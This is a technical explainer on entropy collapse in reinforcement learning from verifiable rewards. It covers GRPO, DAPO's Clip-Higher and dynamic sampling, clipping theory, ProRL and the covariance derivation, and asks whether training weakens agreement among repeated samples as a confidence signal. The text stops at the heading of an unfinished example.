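# Entropy collapse in verifiable-reward training and the loss of uncertainty signals from repeated sampling

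## Repeated sampling as a measure of uncertainty, and training on correct answers

Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in the randomness of a language model's output during reinforcement learning. Engineers have observed it in training runs that reward a model for answers an automatic check can confirm, such as the final number in a mathematics problem. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported it in early experiments. Models trained this way usually answer more questions correctly than before, but they also tend to give much the same response every time someone repeats a question.

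That second effect matters because someone who cannot check an answer can ask the model the same question ten times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. If training makes the answers agree whether or not they are right, that warning is lost. It is hard to establish whether training does this, because a model's wording can become more predictable without its final answers becoming more uniform, and even if the answers do become more uniform, agreement can still help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Evidence for one of these changes is often mistaken for evidence of another.

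### Tokens, sampling and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. A random draw from those probabilities picks the next token, and the process repeats until the response ends. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the model, viewed as this probability distribution, the policy, and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The probability of a whole response $o$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

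$$\pi_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

Temperature controls how random the draw is. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most probable token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding.

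Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the next token it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t}) \, \ln \pi_\theta(v \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the natural logarithm gives a result in units called nats. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is zero. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69 nats; a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. The average of $H_t$ over the tokens of the model's own responses is the token entropy, or policy entropy, and entropy collapse refers to this average.

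A user usually cares about the final answer and much less about the wording on the way to it. Let $p(a)$ be the share of $k$ sampled responses that end in the answer $a$. The answer entropy is then

$$H_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$$

It is zero when all the samples agree and reaches its maximum, $\ln k$, when every sample gives a different answer.

Either token entropy or answer entropy can be high while the other is low. If a model knows dozens of ways to word a proof, and all of them end in the same number, its token entropy is high but its answer entropy is zero. If a 1,000-token response has only one uncertain token, an even choice between two methods that lead to different answers, the answer entropy is 0.69 nats. The average token entropy is that figure divided by 1,000, or about 0.0007 nats, which would look like total collapse on any training chart.

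### Agreement between samples

Sampling the same question many times began as a way to raise accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, self-consistency, for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It samples several responses, discards the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. In one test question, a cyclist on a 60-mile ride stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations.

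With 40 samples per question, self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the response, adjusted for length, and got 74.1 per cent. The weights made almost no difference because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its solutions, correct and incorrect. How often a final answer appeared was therefore a much better indicator of correctness than the probability of any single response. But the count depends on variety among the responses. When Wang and colleagues replaced random sampling with beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations, the vote was less accurate, and they attributed this to the responses being too similar.

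The same votes yield a confidence score. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples matching the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested that a low share could serve as a sign of low confidence. This share is the agreement:

$$A(q) = \max_a \, p(a)$$

Counting votes is easy when answers are numbers or option letters. It is harder when they are sentences, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with one meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping responses before measuring their spread. A smaller language model judges, for each pair, whether the first answer implies the second and the second implies the first, in the context of the question. Answers that imply each other go into one group $c$, the probabilities within the group add up, and the entropy over groups is the semantic entropy:

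$$SE(q) = -\sum_c p(c \mid q) \ln p(c \mid q), \qquad p(c \mid q) = \sum_{o \in c} \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$$

In their illustration, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) and "London" (0.1). The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats, and it drops to 0.33 when the first two answers are grouped because they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that doesn't need probabilities and instead estimates the entropy from the number of samples in each group. In a mathematics problem, answers have the same meaning when they have the same value, so this version is the answer entropy.

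All these methods assume that wrong answers vary more than correct ones. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning processes, even when diverse, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do. This is to be expected because a problem usually has one right answer and a great many wrong ones, so independent mistakes should lead to different answers. Kuhn and colleagues found this pattern when they sampled ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, without training it further. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA dataset, the model produced an average of 3.89 distinct meanings when its answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage, the gap was narrower, at 1.77 against 1.27.

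Self-consistency relies on a weaker form of the assumption than a confidence score does. Voting returns the right answer if the model samples that answer more often than any other on the same question. Agreement works as a confidence score only if winning shares are also larger on questions the model gets right than on questions it gets wrong. Voting could therefore keep improving a model's accuracy after its vote shares had become little help in judging which winning answers to trust.

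Ten samples are enough to show how the score works and how it fails. Suppose they split 4, 3, 2 and 1 over four different answers. Agreement is 0.4, and the answer entropy is

$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 1.28 \text{ nats}$$

On another question, nine samples give the same wrong answer and one gives something else, so agreement is 0.9 and the answer entropy is 0.33. A system that withholds any answer with agreement below 0.7 would withhold its answer to the first question and give the wrong answer to the second. Using entropy instead of agreement does not help, because both depend only on the vote counts, which are the same for a 9-to-1 split whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) use the entropy form of the rule in *When Models Hesitate*, answering when $H_{\text{ans}} \le \tau$ and abstaining otherwise. Lowering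 the threshold $\tau$ improves accuracy but leaves more questions unanswered. Any $\tau$ low enough to stop the 9-to-1 error also stops every correct answer that has a 9-to-1 majority.

Farquhar and colleagues explicitly limited their method to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have produced a different answer. Their example is a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers G12D. They excluded errors that a model repeats consistently because of common misconceptions in its training data or systematic failures of reasoning, as well as cases where a model is confidently wrong because its training objectives systematically produce bad behaviour. This was a reasonable boundary in 2024, but it leaves open what happens if training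 turns arbitrary errors into consistent ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be wrong in two ways, and only one of them is easy to fix. Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers: among answers with a score of 0.8, about 80 per cent should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, write as

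$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \, \bigl| a(B_m) - c(B_m) \bigr|$$

The $N$ answers go into $M$ bins by confidence, and $a(B_m)$ and $c(B_m)$ are the accuracy and average confidence in bin $m$. A value of zero means perfect calibration. The formula applies to any confidence score from 0 to 1, which can be agreement among samples, the probability the model assigns to its own response, or a figure the model states in words when asked.

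Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that ranks answers no better than chance and 1 for a score that ranks them perfectly.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. It gives a confidence of 0.99 on five questions, four of which it gets right, and 0.90 on the other five, of which it gets one right. Its calibration is very poor. With the two confidence levels in separate bins, the ECE is $0.5 \times |0.8 - 0.99| + 0.5 \times |0.2 - 0.90| = 0.445$. But its confidence still ranks the answers well. Of the 25 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in 16, the same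 confidence in 8 and a lower one in 1. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80.

| Confidence score on the ten questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on five (four right), 0.90 on five (one right) | 0.445 | 0.80 |
| The same, with 0.99 relabelled 0.80 and 0.90 relabelled 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 |

Relabelling the two levels removes the calibration error completely but does not change the ranking. No rescaling that preserves order changes the AUROC. Arana and colleagues credit Guo and colleagues (2017) with the standard correction of this kind, temperature scaling, which softens an overconfident network's probabilities by a factor chosen on questions with known answers. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, where the score is perfectly calibrated but does not help in deciding which answers to trust. Suppose a model's samples always agree,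 so that agreement is 1.0 on all ten questions. Rescaling can turn 1.0 into 0.5 to match the average accuracy, but it cannot give the right answers a different score from the wrong ones, so telling them apart requires some other source of information.

By this measure, sampling worked well before 2025, though far from perfectly. Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for counting the distinct answers. They also found that the result depended on the sampling temperature, with the best discrimination on TriviaQA at 0.5. Higher temperatures made the answers more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger test, with 30 combinations of dataset and model from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and ten samples per question. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy computed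 on the raw token sequences and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true. They took the result as evidence that a large share of these models' errors were arbitrary. An AUROC of 0.79 still means that semantic entropy ranks about a fifth of the right-wrong pairs in the wrong order.

Those models all predate the widespread use of training on verifiable rewards, so their scores don't show whether agreement between samples remains a useful signal after such training. Arana and colleagues tested newer commercial models on a small scale, with five samples on each of 130 prompts, and got AUROCs for answer entropy from 0.643 (GPT-4o) to 0.799 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). The GPT-4o figure is based on few errors, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.514 to 0.768. In the pooled results, the AUROC was 0.963 on prompts with a formal constraint, such as a request for a list in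 a fixed format, but 0.680 on GSM8K problems, the task closest to what verifiable-reward training uses.

### Training on checked answers

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that responses with high reward become more likely. In earlier work on language models, the reward usually came from a second network trained to score responses. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Ma and colleagues trace to Lambert and colleagues (2024), replaces that network with a program that checks the final answer. The program returns 1 if the answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise; *DAPO* uses 1 and −1. The reward does not depend on the quality of the reasoning or on how many other samples have the same answer.

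The most common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model by the company DeepSeek. GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains an extra network, the value function, to predict the reward, so that the trainer can tell whether a response did better or worse than expected. GRPO drops this network and estimates the expected reward from the rewards of a group of responses to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves memory and that practitioners often use far more samples per question with GRPO than with PPO.

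One round of training begins with sampling. For each question in a batch, the current policy, frozen for the moment as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a group of $G$ responses; *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The checker then assigns each response its reward $r_i$. From the rewards the trainer computes an advantage for every response, which says how far it came out above or below its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

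With rewards of 0 and 1, if a share $p$ of the group is right, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each right response gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight with two right, these are +1.73 and −0.58. With six right, they are +0.58 and −1.73. The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger push per response, upwards for a success and downwards for a failure. Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages because the formula normalizes the rewards.

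The last step is the update. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, including tokens in lines of reasoning that had nothing to do with the outcome. For each token the trainer computes the ratio between its probability under the new weights and under the old:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

and then changes the weights so as to increase

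$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Bigl\{\min\bigl[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\bigr] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Bigr\}$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ commonly 0.2. If the advantage is positive, raising a token's probability increases the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the gradient for the token is zero. For a token that started at 0.50, this happens at 0.60. If the advantage is negative, the cut-off is a ratio of 0.8. Each round samples from the updated policy and applies the limit relative to it, so small steps can still add up to a very large change. The final term, $\beta D_{\text{KL}}$, penalises distance from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04, while *DAPO* left it out, arguing that a model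 learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, each one equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to it, which avoids a division by zero.) This happens when every response is right, which is mostly harmless, but also when every response is wrong, even if they all give the same wrong answer. The reward then does not push the model away from that answer. Only the penalty term, if there is one, and the side effects of updates on other questions can change it.

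Such groups need not be rare. If the policy answers a hard question correctly 1 per cent of the time, a group of 16 samples contains no right answer with probability $0.99^{16}$, or 85 per cent. With 64 samples, the probability is still 53 per cent. GRPO therefore gets the least corrective signal on questions where a large, stable majority of samples give the same wrong answer, which is where agreement is most misleading.

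*DeepSeekMath* gave an early sign of how this training affects the spread of answers. It compared its model before and after reinforcement learning on two measures. Maj@K, or self-consistency, is the accuracy of the majority answer among $K$ samples. Pass@k is the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ per sample, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a success rate of 0.2 gives 89 per cent with ten samples. The two measures can disagree. If the right answer in the 4-3-2-1 split above is the one that came up once, the question counts as solved under pass@10 but failed under Maj@10.

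Reinforcement learning raised Maj@K but not Pass@K on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. *DeepSeekMath* concluded that the gain seemed to come from making correct answers the model could already produce more likely, not from improving its underlying ability. That run used a learned reward model trained on judgements of correctness, so it only approximates training with a checker. Neither measure shows how large the majority is on questions the model still gets wrong, which are the ones a confidence score has to flag.

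## The DAPO run: entropy collapse observed and a wider clipping range

The *DAPO* team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, tried to match a result that DeepSeek had published without enough detail for others to repeat it. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning and scored 47 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems with integer answers. In March 2025 the team reported that the same model trained with plain GRPO had scored only 30 per cent, and named entropy collapse as one cause of the shortfall.

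Each training round used 512 questions with 16 responses each, or 8,192 responses in all. The team split these into 16 batches and updated the weights once per batch. The clipping limit was the usual 0.2 in both directions, and there was no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Token entropy fell quickly, and in some cases the responses to the same question became nearly identical. The team took this as a sign that the model had stopped exploring and settled too early on one way of answering. They did not report how often this happened or whether the shared answers were right.

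In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later measured the fall in entropy using DAPO's training questions and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and was soon close to zero.

### Clip-Higher

The DAPO team attributed part of the entropy collapse to the upper clipping limit. The limit applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so less likely tokens have less room to rise. With a limit of 0.2, a token at 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one round before its gradient drops to zero. For a token at 0.9 the bound is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so training can push that token to 0.999 without hitting the limit. No token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, can hit it. The team found that the tokens that did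 hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

Clip-Higher, the team's remedy, sets separate limits on raising and lowering a token's probability. The ratio can now range from $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$, with $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ still at 0.2 and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ at 0.28. The change is modest, since a token with probability 0.01 can now reach only 0.0128 in one round. If every round raised it to the limit, it would need 16 rounds to reach 0.5, compared with 22 under the old setting.

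The team left the lower limit unchanged because widening it would let training push the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. A token at 0.01 that loses a fifth of its probability in each of ten rounds ends up at about 0.001. With a lower limit of 0.28, it could fall below 0.0004. Once a token almost never appears in samples, a later reward is unlikely to bring it back.

With Clip-Higher, entropy stayed higher and the samples were more varied. The team came to prefer a slow rise in entropy over the course of training, but they associated very high entropy with gibberish and repetition. The gain in accuracy was small. They added their changes to plain GRPO one at a time:

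| Configuration | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | +2 |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 | +3 |
| + equal weight for every token in the batch | 42 | +1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | +8 |

Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points. That figure is uncertain because the team gave only one score per configuration, and the gain attributed to each change can depend on the order in which the changes were added. Engineers reran the training and published their results in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the open-source library that DAPO uses. They got 52 per cent with the full method, 50 without dynamic sampling, and 44 without either dynamic sampling or the equal token weights. By these results, dynamic sampling adds 2 points and the token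 weights add 6, almost the reverse of the original ranking, although the 44 per cent run used different hardware and software. None of the reruns left out Clip-Higher. The engineers also explained that the best run in the original work did not ignore cut-off responses, so the table's last row does not include every change above it.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* reports that the number of groups with only right answers, which contribute nothing to an update, grew during training. This left fewer useful questions in each batch and made the gradient noisier. Dynamic sampling keeps drawing questions and discards every group with 0 or 16 right answers until the batch is full. In verl's example settings, the trainer draws 1,536 questions at a time to fill a batch of 512, and stops with an error if ten draws are not enough. The extra sampling did not slow training much, because the model reached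 the same accuracy in fewer steps.

The filter keeps only groups with at least one right answer and one wrong one. It discards a group whose samples all agree, whether the shared answer is right or wrong, and also a group with 16 different wrong answers. The discarded groups had no corrective signal to lose, but the filter does not supply any. A question on which the model always gives the same wrong answer never enters an update. One right response out of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26, so training can respond strongly to a rare success, but only if that success is sampled.

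### Opposite effects of the two limits

The DAPO team had justified Clip-Higher with an example and a training curve. In September 2025 Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a theory that covers both limits. They worked with a simplified model in which every token in every context has its own adjustable parameter, and derived the change in next-token entropy from one update. For one of the two update rules they studied, natural policy gradient, the change is approximately

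$$\Delta H \approx \eta\, d\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[A\,S] + p\,\mathbb{E}[A^{-}S \mid \text{low}] - q\,\mathbb{E}[A^{+}S \mid \text{high}]\Bigr), \qquad S = -\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - H$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ measures how often the context $s$ comes up, and $A$ is the advantage. $A^{-}$ is the size of a negative advantage and $A^{+}$ the size of a positive one; each is zero when the advantage has the other sign. The quantity $S$ is positive for an unlikely token and negative for a likely one. The probability of drawing a token whose ratio has fallen below the lower limit is $p$, and the probability of drawing one whose ratio has risen above the upper limit is $q$.

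The first term is the effect of the reward without clipping. The other two terms have opposite signs. If the clipped tokens are mostly unlikely ones, lower clipping raises entropy because it stops training from making a rare token even less likely, while upper clipping reduces entropy because it stops training from making a rare token more likely. Despite its name, Clip-Higher reduces upper clipping, since it raises the upper limit and fewer tokens reach it, and this increases entropy.

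Whether the clipped tokens are unlikely depends on the shape of the model's distribution. Park and colleagues proved the result for contexts where a single token has nearly all the probability, then checked how common such contexts are. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before any reinforcement learning, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 per cent of positions in the model's responses to GSM8K problems. After 360 training steps, the figure was 92 per cent.

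They tested the theory by replacing the reward with a coin flip. A random reward favours no token, so the first term of the equation vanishes and any steady drift in entropy has to come from clipping. With both limits at 0.2, entropy fell in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. Removing the upper limit made entropy rise. In a network with random initial weights, whose next-token distribution is almost uniform, entropy stayed nearly constant over 30 passes through the data, even with much tighter limits of 0.02. The drift therefore seems to require the peaked distributions that pretraining produces.

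Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also concluded, from a separate derivation, that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards. They found that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal and that lower entropy alone does not guarantee better accuracy. A model can therefore become more certain about its next token during training that contains no information about which answers are right, which complicates using its randomness as a sign of doubt.

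The equation only approximates real training, which uses a more complicated optimizer and shares parameters across contexts. Park and colleagues therefore compared the limits directly, using correctness rewards. They made four identical copies of a partly trained Qwen2.5-3B model and its optimizer, gave each the same next update with a different combination of limits switched on, and measured entropy on the same text. Over this single update, out of the thousands in a training run, switching on the lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005 on average, and switching on the upper limit alone lowered it by 0.0016.

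### Clipping under true rewards

In full training runs with true rewards, removing the upper limit again left entropy higher than in the standard setting, and removing the lower limit left it lower. But entropy now fell even without the upper limit, whereas under random rewards it had risen in that setting. The reward itself therefore lowers entropy, which Park and colleagues attributed to the suppression of incorrect reasoning paths.

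Xu and colleagues have stronger evidence for this. They compared GRPO with eight updates per batch of samples and with only one. With one update, the new and old policies are still identical when the trainer computes the gradient, so every probability ratio between them is exactly 1 and clipping cannot act. Entropy collapsed in almost the same way in both runs. So clipping can speed up or slow down the collapse but isn't necessary for it, and Clip-Higher has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

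Park and colleagues also measured what the extra entropy does to the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's questions, three times per setting, and tested it with 32 samples per problem on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two easier sets. The averages over the four sets, with standard deviations across the runs, were:

| Clipping | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
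| Lower limit off | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
| Upper limit off | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more AIME 2024 problems at least once, but its average accuracy barely changed. Pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2 per cent, while average accuracy went from 14.3 to 14.6 per cent. Dividing average accuracy by pass@32 gives the average success rate on problems the model could solve at all, which fell from 54 to 38 per cent. The final answers to those problems had become less uniform, so in this case the change went beyond wording. AIME 2025 did not show the same pattern, because average accuracy rose there too, from 7.7 to 11.0 per cent.

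In the repeated runs, average accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.5 points between runs with the same settings. Noise of that size in the DAPO experiments, which used a larger model, could account for much of the 2 points credited to Clip-Higher.

More entropy is not always better, and entropy is particularly sensitive to the lower limit. Park and colleagues tried 15 combinations of the two limits on GSM8K and found that entropy correlated strongly with pass@32 but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Entropy exploded at a lower limit of 0.1 but not at 0.15. In separate runs reported in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), entropy rose throughout training with a lower limit of 0.1 and fell rapidly towards zero at 0.2 or above. Accuracy suffered at both extremes. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026)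 replaces the fixed limits with ones that depend on the token's probability, so that unlikely tokens get more room to rise and likely tokens get less.

### ProRL: the same devices in longer training

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) combined Clip-Higher and dynamic sampling with several other measures to keep a small model improving for much longer. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason at length, on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They set the upper clipping limit to 0.4, compared with DAPO's 0.28, and kept the lower one at 0.2. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, although they found that a high temperature only delayed the entropy collapse.

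Unlike the DAPO team, Liu and colleagues kept a penalty for moving away from a reference model, with a weight of 0.0001. They argued that the DAPO team's reason for dropping it does not apply to a model that can already reason at length, and that the penalty helps to preserve entropy. However, the penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference, until it holds back further learning. They therefore replaced the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. When scores on programming problems dropped sharply towards the end of the first run, such a reset restored them. The full recipe consisted of eight successive runs and took about 16,000 GPU-hours.

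In their comparison, entropy collapsed early under plain GRPO without the penalty. Clip-Higher, the penalty and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the collapse somewhat. Setting the lower clipping limit to 0.1 raised entropy, as Park and colleagues' theory predicts, but the model learned less well than with 0.2.

### Entropy and accuracy without calibration

Both teams monitored entropy to judge whether the model could keep improving. Liu and colleagues tracked it alongside response length, distance from the reference model and validation scores. The *DAPO* team tracked response length, reward, entropy and average token probability during training, as well as accuracy on AIME. They did not measure calibration or test whether any confidence score could separate right answers from wrong ones.

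The DAPO team drew 32 responses to each AIME problem, all ending in integers that are easy to compare, so they could have calculated the agreement among the answers to each problem and checked it against correctness. They published accuracy scores but no such comparison. The higher token entropy under Clip-Higher is no substitute, because the responses could vary more in wording without varying more in their final answers. Wu and colleagues later measured the answer entropy of both the DAPO and ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash* (2025).

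## The covariance analysis: why entropy falls during training

Entropy collapsed in Xu and colleagues' runs even when clipping could not take effect, so the reward itself must be able to lower it. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had proposed a reason in May 2025, two months after the DAPO report. The rewarded responses are mostly ones that were already likely under the model, and making them likelier narrows the distribution. Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula relating accuracy to entropy and designed two methods to slow the collapse.

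### Accuracy as a function of entropy

The experiments used 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeekMath families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming problems. The clipping limit was 0.2 in both directions, with no entropy bonus and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. In every run, token entropy dropped sharply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on separate test problems rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94 and 93 per cent, so the last two-thirds of training changed little.

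Plotting accuracy $R$ against token entropy $H$ gave a curve that two constants could describe:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. For example, with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, accuracy is 31 per cent at an entropy of 0.5 nats and 50 per cent at zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the formula caps accuracy at $b - a$. Cui and colleagues concluded that a model trained without entropy control gains accuracy by losing entropy, and stops improving when it has no entropy left.

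They tested the formula by fitting it to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and predicting the next 200. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For one model, the same curve fitted runs with GRPO and with two other algorithms that calculate the advantage differently, which suggests that the constants don't depend on the algorithm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the constants also changed smoothly with model size, so small models could be used to estimate a larger model's ceiling.

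The fit is weaker evidence than it seems that training trades entropy for accuracy. In each run, entropy falls while accuracy rises, and both level off at about the same time. A smooth curve with two adjustable constants can closely fit this pattern whether or not the fall in entropy causes the rise in accuracy. The exponential form adds little, because at low entropy it is almost a straight line. At 0.25 nats, for example, $e^H$ is 1.28 and $1 + H$ is 1.25. The formula also takes entropy as an input, so it cannot predict how fast entropy will fall.

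Cui and colleagues did not claim the relationship between entropy and accuracy was universal. They noted that researchers who used other models, or trained on responses from a different policy, had seen other patterns. In one exception, Chen and colleagues' random rewards lowered entropy without reliably improving accuracy. Later experiments have also raised accuracy without reducing entropy.

At the end of the curve, where entropy is exactly zero, repeated sampling would give no uncertainty signal, because all samples for a question would agree. Near-zero entropy per token can still leave a lot of uncertainty about the whole response, because the response's entropy is the sum over its tokens. An average of 0.01 nats over 1,000 tokens adds up to 10 nats, the entropy of an even choice among about 22,000 responses, whose final answers may or may not differ.

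### Deriving the change in entropy

A language model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the logit of token $a$ in a given context,

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Training changes the logits, so the first step is to find how the entropy responds to a small change in one of them. Differentiating gives

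$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\,\bigl[\ln \pi(a) + H\bigr]$$

By definition, $-H$ is the average of $\ln \pi$ over the distribution, so the bracket is the token's log-probability minus that average. It is positive for likely tokens and negative for unlikely ones, so raising a likely token's logit lowers the entropy, and raising an unlikely token's logit increases it.

An update changes every logit by some amount $\Delta z_a$. If the changes are small, their effects add up:

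$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bigl[\ln \pi(a) + H\bigr]\,\Delta z_a = -\,\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\bigl(\ln \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\bigr)$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens whose logits rise most are the ones that were already likely. Entropy then falls.

How the logits change depends on the training algorithm. Under natural policy gradient, which adjusts each step for its effect on the output distribution, the logit change is the step size times the advantage, $\Delta z_a = \eta A(a)$. Under the ordinary policy gradient it also includes the token's own probability, $\Delta z_a = \eta\, \pi(a) A(a)$. The results are

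$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\ln \pi(a),\, A(a)\bigr) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\bigl(\ln \pi(a),\, \pi(a) A(a)\bigr)$$

The first is also the reward term in the equation that Park and colleagues published four months later, which adds the two clipping terms. Cui and colleagues credit the natural-gradient version to Jiacai Liu, who published it earlier that year.

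The derivation makes several simplifications. It gives every token in every context its own independent logit, whereas a real network computes all its logits from shared weights. It keeps only the first-order effect of a small step and leaves out clipping. It also uses the exact average over all possible tokens, while actual training uses only the sampled tokens. Finally, it treats the mix of contexts as fixed, although an update that changes what the model writes also changes which contexts come up later.

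### An example with three answers

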